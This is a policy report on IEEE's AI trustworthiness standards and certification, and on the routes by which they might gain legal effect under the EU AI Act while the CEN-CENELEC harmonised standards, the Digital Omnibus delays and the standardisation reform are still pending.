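IEEE's most ambitious project with European partners is a common method for rating how trustworthy an AI system is. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (21 November 2024) names three partners: the German electrical engineering association VDE, the French association Positive AI, and the French research institute IRT SystemX. The specification combines CertifAIEd with Positive AI's framework and VDE SPEC 90012, a method for describing how far a product respects particular values.

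The specification grades an AI system on six principles, including human oversight, privacy and fairness, instead of giving a single pass or fail. The partners intended it as the basis for an "AI Trust label" and invited companies and policymakers to help develop one. IEEE planned to promote the label by expanding CertifAIEd.

The announcement describes the specification as following the "recommendations" of the AI Act. But the Act imposes legal requirements on high-risk systems, and a good grade would not prove that a system meets them. For example, a system could score well for fairness and privacy and still lack the logs that the Act requires.

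The partners gave the specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard, P8000.1, which was still a draft in mid-2026. IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* reports that the group approved a first version on 22 April 2026, and IEEE SA's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* shows a project authorisation dated 4 June. The draft adds a seventh score, for accountability. The working group says the standard is intended as the basis for a rating service and a certification programme, so the label still appears to be a plan. VDE continues to offer its own specification separately.

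### Evidence that people use the standards

Most claims about use come from IEEE. In the 2024 announcement, it reported that 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised CertifAIEd assessors. That figure shows interest in the training, but not how many AI systems the assessors have certified. The announcement also quotes an IEEE SA director as saying that MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, had used the Joint Specification to develop its quality and testing standards.

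IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance* (2025) calls CertifAIEd "compatible" with the AI Act and cites the JRC study as recognition of IEEE's work. The study does not establish that compatibility. The JRC praised several of the standards but found substantial gaps in CertifAIEd's criteria, and it did not review the privacy criteria. The full certification process became available only after the review, and the JRC suggested studying it in future.

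There is less independent evidence. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000, which shows that other standards bodies valued it, and the JRC described it as already in practical use but gave no examples. Researchers have used IEEE 7001 in at least one experiment. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes how they followed the standard's provisions for non-expert users and the public when designing a robot's behaviour. In the transparent condition, the robot gave people more information and used gestures to support it, and the room had signs.

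That is a clear case of someone applying the standard, but in a laboratory, not a commercial product. IEEE SA's 2025 statement mentions "manufacturer certifications" without naming a manufacturer, and IEEE Europe is still asking organisations for testimonials about the effects of its standards.

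## IEEE and the AI Act's reliance on CEN-CENELEC standards, from 2021

By the end of July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, a standard on quality management. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards are late, and the Commission now wants to give other standards bodies a larger role. IEEE could benefit, but no formal IEEE position on CEN and CENELEC's role has been found.

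### How the work fell behind schedule

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission made its first standardisation request, with a deadline of April 2025, in May 2023. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act then, so the experts began drafting before they had a final legal text.

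In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission replaced its request to match the adopted Act and moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the high-risk rules were due to start. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met the new deadline, the Commission would have had almost no time to assess the standards, and companies almost none to apply them.

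CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI drafts can skip the formal vote if they pass the enquiry among national standards bodies. JTC 21 addresses the enquiry comments in the standard's next version. For example, if a national body points out that the logging standard omits an important type of event, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the first version without it. They call the measure exceptional and temporary.

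The quality management standard may not have needed the shortcut. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the original proposal, the start date depended on when standards and common specifications became available. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* describes a transition period that would begin once these were in place, and a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

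Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the original start date.

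The rules will now apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. If a standard is missing, providers will have to show compliance with that part of the Act by other means, perhaps including an IEEE standard.

### Which standards exist in December 2026

The published standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. It deals with how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026, 15 months after the first deadline.

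At least two other requested standards had reached the enquiry stage by May 2026:

- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** JTC 21's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for enquiry that month.
- **Logging (prEN 18229-1).** The enquiry stage began on 28 May 2026. The catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's assessment and for providers to adapt before the first high-risk rules apply.

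In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has cited EN 18286 since. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard as "in force" from 14 October 2026, but that does not establish a citation. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity should check the Official Journal for one.

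JTC 21's total output can also be a misleading measure of progress. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which is outside the ten areas of the Commission's request.

### What IEEE has said about the European system

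IEEE had several opportunities to comment formally. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in 2020 and the AI Act proposal in 2021. Between 2023 and 2025 it also consulted three times on Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation. The last consultation closed on 17 December 2025.

No IEEE reply to any of these has been confirmed. Some may exist, because Pellegrino lists AI among the subjects of the EPPC's consultation responses. The Commission's consultation pages are the best place to check, since IEEE's entry in the Transparency Register may not list every reply.

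The EPPC was still preparing its paper on AI in October 2024. It is unconfirmed whether IEEE has since published the paper or whether the paper makes any recommendations.

In its 2025 statement on AI governance, IEEE SA promotes its own standards and certification but does not take a position on whether CEN and CENELEC should keep their special status.

There is no confirmed remark on CEN and CENELEC's role by Clara Neppel in Vienna or Alpesh Shah at IEEE SA. Both are staff, and staff remarks would not set IEEE policy.

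Other bodies outside the European system did respond to the consultations. *EC Opens Public Consultation for European Standardization System Regulation* (ANSI, 2024) says that the American National Standards Institute replied on behalf of its members in 2023 and planned a coordinated response in 2024. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of the main standards body for the internet, published its comments (IAB, 2025) on the last day of the 2025 consultation. Neither organisation represents IEEE, even where their interests overlap.

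### How an IEEE standard could gain legal effect

IEEE cannot write a harmonised standard under current law, but there are four ways its work could still enter the European system or gain a more limited status.

| Route | Effect | Has IEEE used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison with JTC 21 | IEEE can contribute to a European draft, but its own standard gains no legal effect | Unconfirmed |
| Adoption by ISO, then by CEN and CENELEC | The text becomes a European standard, with a presumption of conformity only if it answers a Commission request and the Commission cites it | ISO and IEC have adopted IEEE 7000; European adoption is unconfirmed |
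| Identification for public procurement | Public buyers can refer to the standard in tenders; no presumption of conformity | Unconfirmed for the 7000 series |
| Use in common specifications | Providers that follow the Commission's text get a presumption of conformity | No; the Commission had no plans for common specifications in February 2026 |

#### Liaison with JTC 21

A liaison organisation can follow a committee's work and contribute to it, but cannot vote. Individual IEEE members can also join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Outsiders would find it hard to identify these members, because JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer or other affiliations.

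Copyright could make it harder for JTC 21 to reuse IEEE's text directly. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, so JTC 21 would probably need IEEE's permission to copy passages from IEEE 7001 or 7003. It could use the underlying ideas without copying the wording.

#### Adoption through ISO

Agreements between the European and international bodies allow a European standard to refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. The European Commission gives the Vienna agreements between CEN and ISO as an example.

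IEEE 7000 has completed the first step by becoming ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, but its European adoption is unconfirmed. It is not among the five main published documents listed on Luxembourg's fact sheet, though the fact sheet does not name JTC 21's other 13 published documents.

Even a European version of IEEE 7000 would need to fit the Act before the Commission could cite it. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act's quality management requirements, partly because its concept of "risk" differs fundamentally from the Act's. Given the gaps the JRC found, IEEE 7000 would probably need substantial additions to support the Act's risk management requirements.

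#### Public procurement

Article 13 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets the Commission identify information and communications technology (ICT) specifications that public buyers may refer to, mainly so that different systems can work together. The Commission must first consult the European Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation, in which IEEE's Vienna office has taken part.

If the Commission identified IEEE 7001, for instance, a city buying software to rank housing applications could ask for level 3 transparency for users. The software would then have to explain its rankings to housing staff on request. Meeting that condition might help the supplier win the contract, but would not show that the software complied with the AI Act.

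The 7000 series is not an obvious fit for this route, because most of its standards concern ethics rather than compatibility between systems. Article 13 also excludes international standards, including the ISO version of IEEE 7000.

#### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules if the European standardisation organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. It can do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. The Commission could draw on IEEE's work for these rules, such as the guidance on logging in IEEE 7001. The presumption of conformity would then come from following the Commission's text, not IEEE 7001 itself.

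In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and might issue guidance in the meantime to fill gaps left by the delays.

### Criticism of CEN and CENELEC's process

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its expert groups, which would make JTC 21's minutes and the experts' affiliations public and require consultants to name their clients.

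The Commission replied that it holds no data on the experts' affiliations and that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

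That is weak evidence against the claim of corporate dominance. The Commission did not give a response rate or define "independents". If the term includes self-employed consultants, some of them may work for large companies, which is the problem the complaint describes. A headcount also does not show who does most of the drafting.

The evidence that other groups have a formal role is stronger. Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions follow JTC 21's work, and the EU helps fund them. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards.

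The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked in a letter of 30 April 2026 whether the European Commission has legal powers to make the standards bodies more open (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public should have access to finished harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Anjinho noted that the court has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

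The European Ombudsman issued the final decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The inquiry covered the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not settle whether large companies have too much influence in JTC 21.

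### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission announced a proposal for a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is in development;
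- allow wider use of external technical specifications, under certain conditions;
- let other standards bodies contribute to technical work when needs are urgent or highly specialised;
- clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback;
- provide free access to standards developed under EU law.

The Commission estimates that the measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

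The role of other standards bodies matters most to IEEE, but accounts of the proposal differ on how large that role would be. EUbusiness mentions only contributions to technical work. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, says the Commission could send standardisation requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. If so, the Commission might ask IEEE to write a specification on testing for bias. Neither account names IEEE as a candidate, and the legal effect of such a specification would depend on the final text of the regulation.

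ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that the chosen bodies would also have to publish a list of all the interested parties involved in developing each standard, which would be a new duty for IEEE. Corporate Europe Observatory has demanded much the same for JTC 21.

Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The first high-risk rules are due in December 2027, so the proposal may come too late to affect the first set of AI Act standards.

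### Should the EU give global standards bodies a larger role?

ΕΕΛΛΑΚ argues that opening the system would reduce delays and involve the relevant experts from the start. It points out that many important computing standards come from bodies the EU does not formally recognise. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technologies, also welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Adach says the current system has adapted too little to fast-moving fields such as software.

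JTC 21's missed deadlines support the complaint about speed, but IEEE is not necessarily faster. IEEE took seven years to develop IEEE 7003, a year longer than the European average, which the Commission wants to reduce. IEEE's advantage is that several of its standards already exist, though filling the gaps the JRC found would take time.

Global standards can also reduce fragmentation, because a company can follow one method in several markets. However, ΕΕΛΛΑΚ warns that common specifications could fragment the system by creating a parallel route to compliance, and wants the Commission to keep them as a last resort.

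Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, presented the reform as a way for Europe to keep setting the rules instead of following "standards designed elsewhere". The consumer organisation ANEC wants limited amendments to the current system. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* says faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. Small-business groups support the reform's aims but want stronger representation, according to SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

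The EU could address some of these concerns without excluding IEEE. The Commission checks a harmonised standard before citing it, and Parliament or a national government can object afterwards. The law could apply the same controls to an IEEE standard.

National representation would be harder to reproduce. CEN and CENELEC's national members vote on drafts and then adopt the finished standards as national ones. IEEE SA's members are individuals and organisations, so countries do not vote on its standards in this way. If the Commission asked IEEE to write a specification for the AI Act, the EU would need another way to give smaller countries a say in it.
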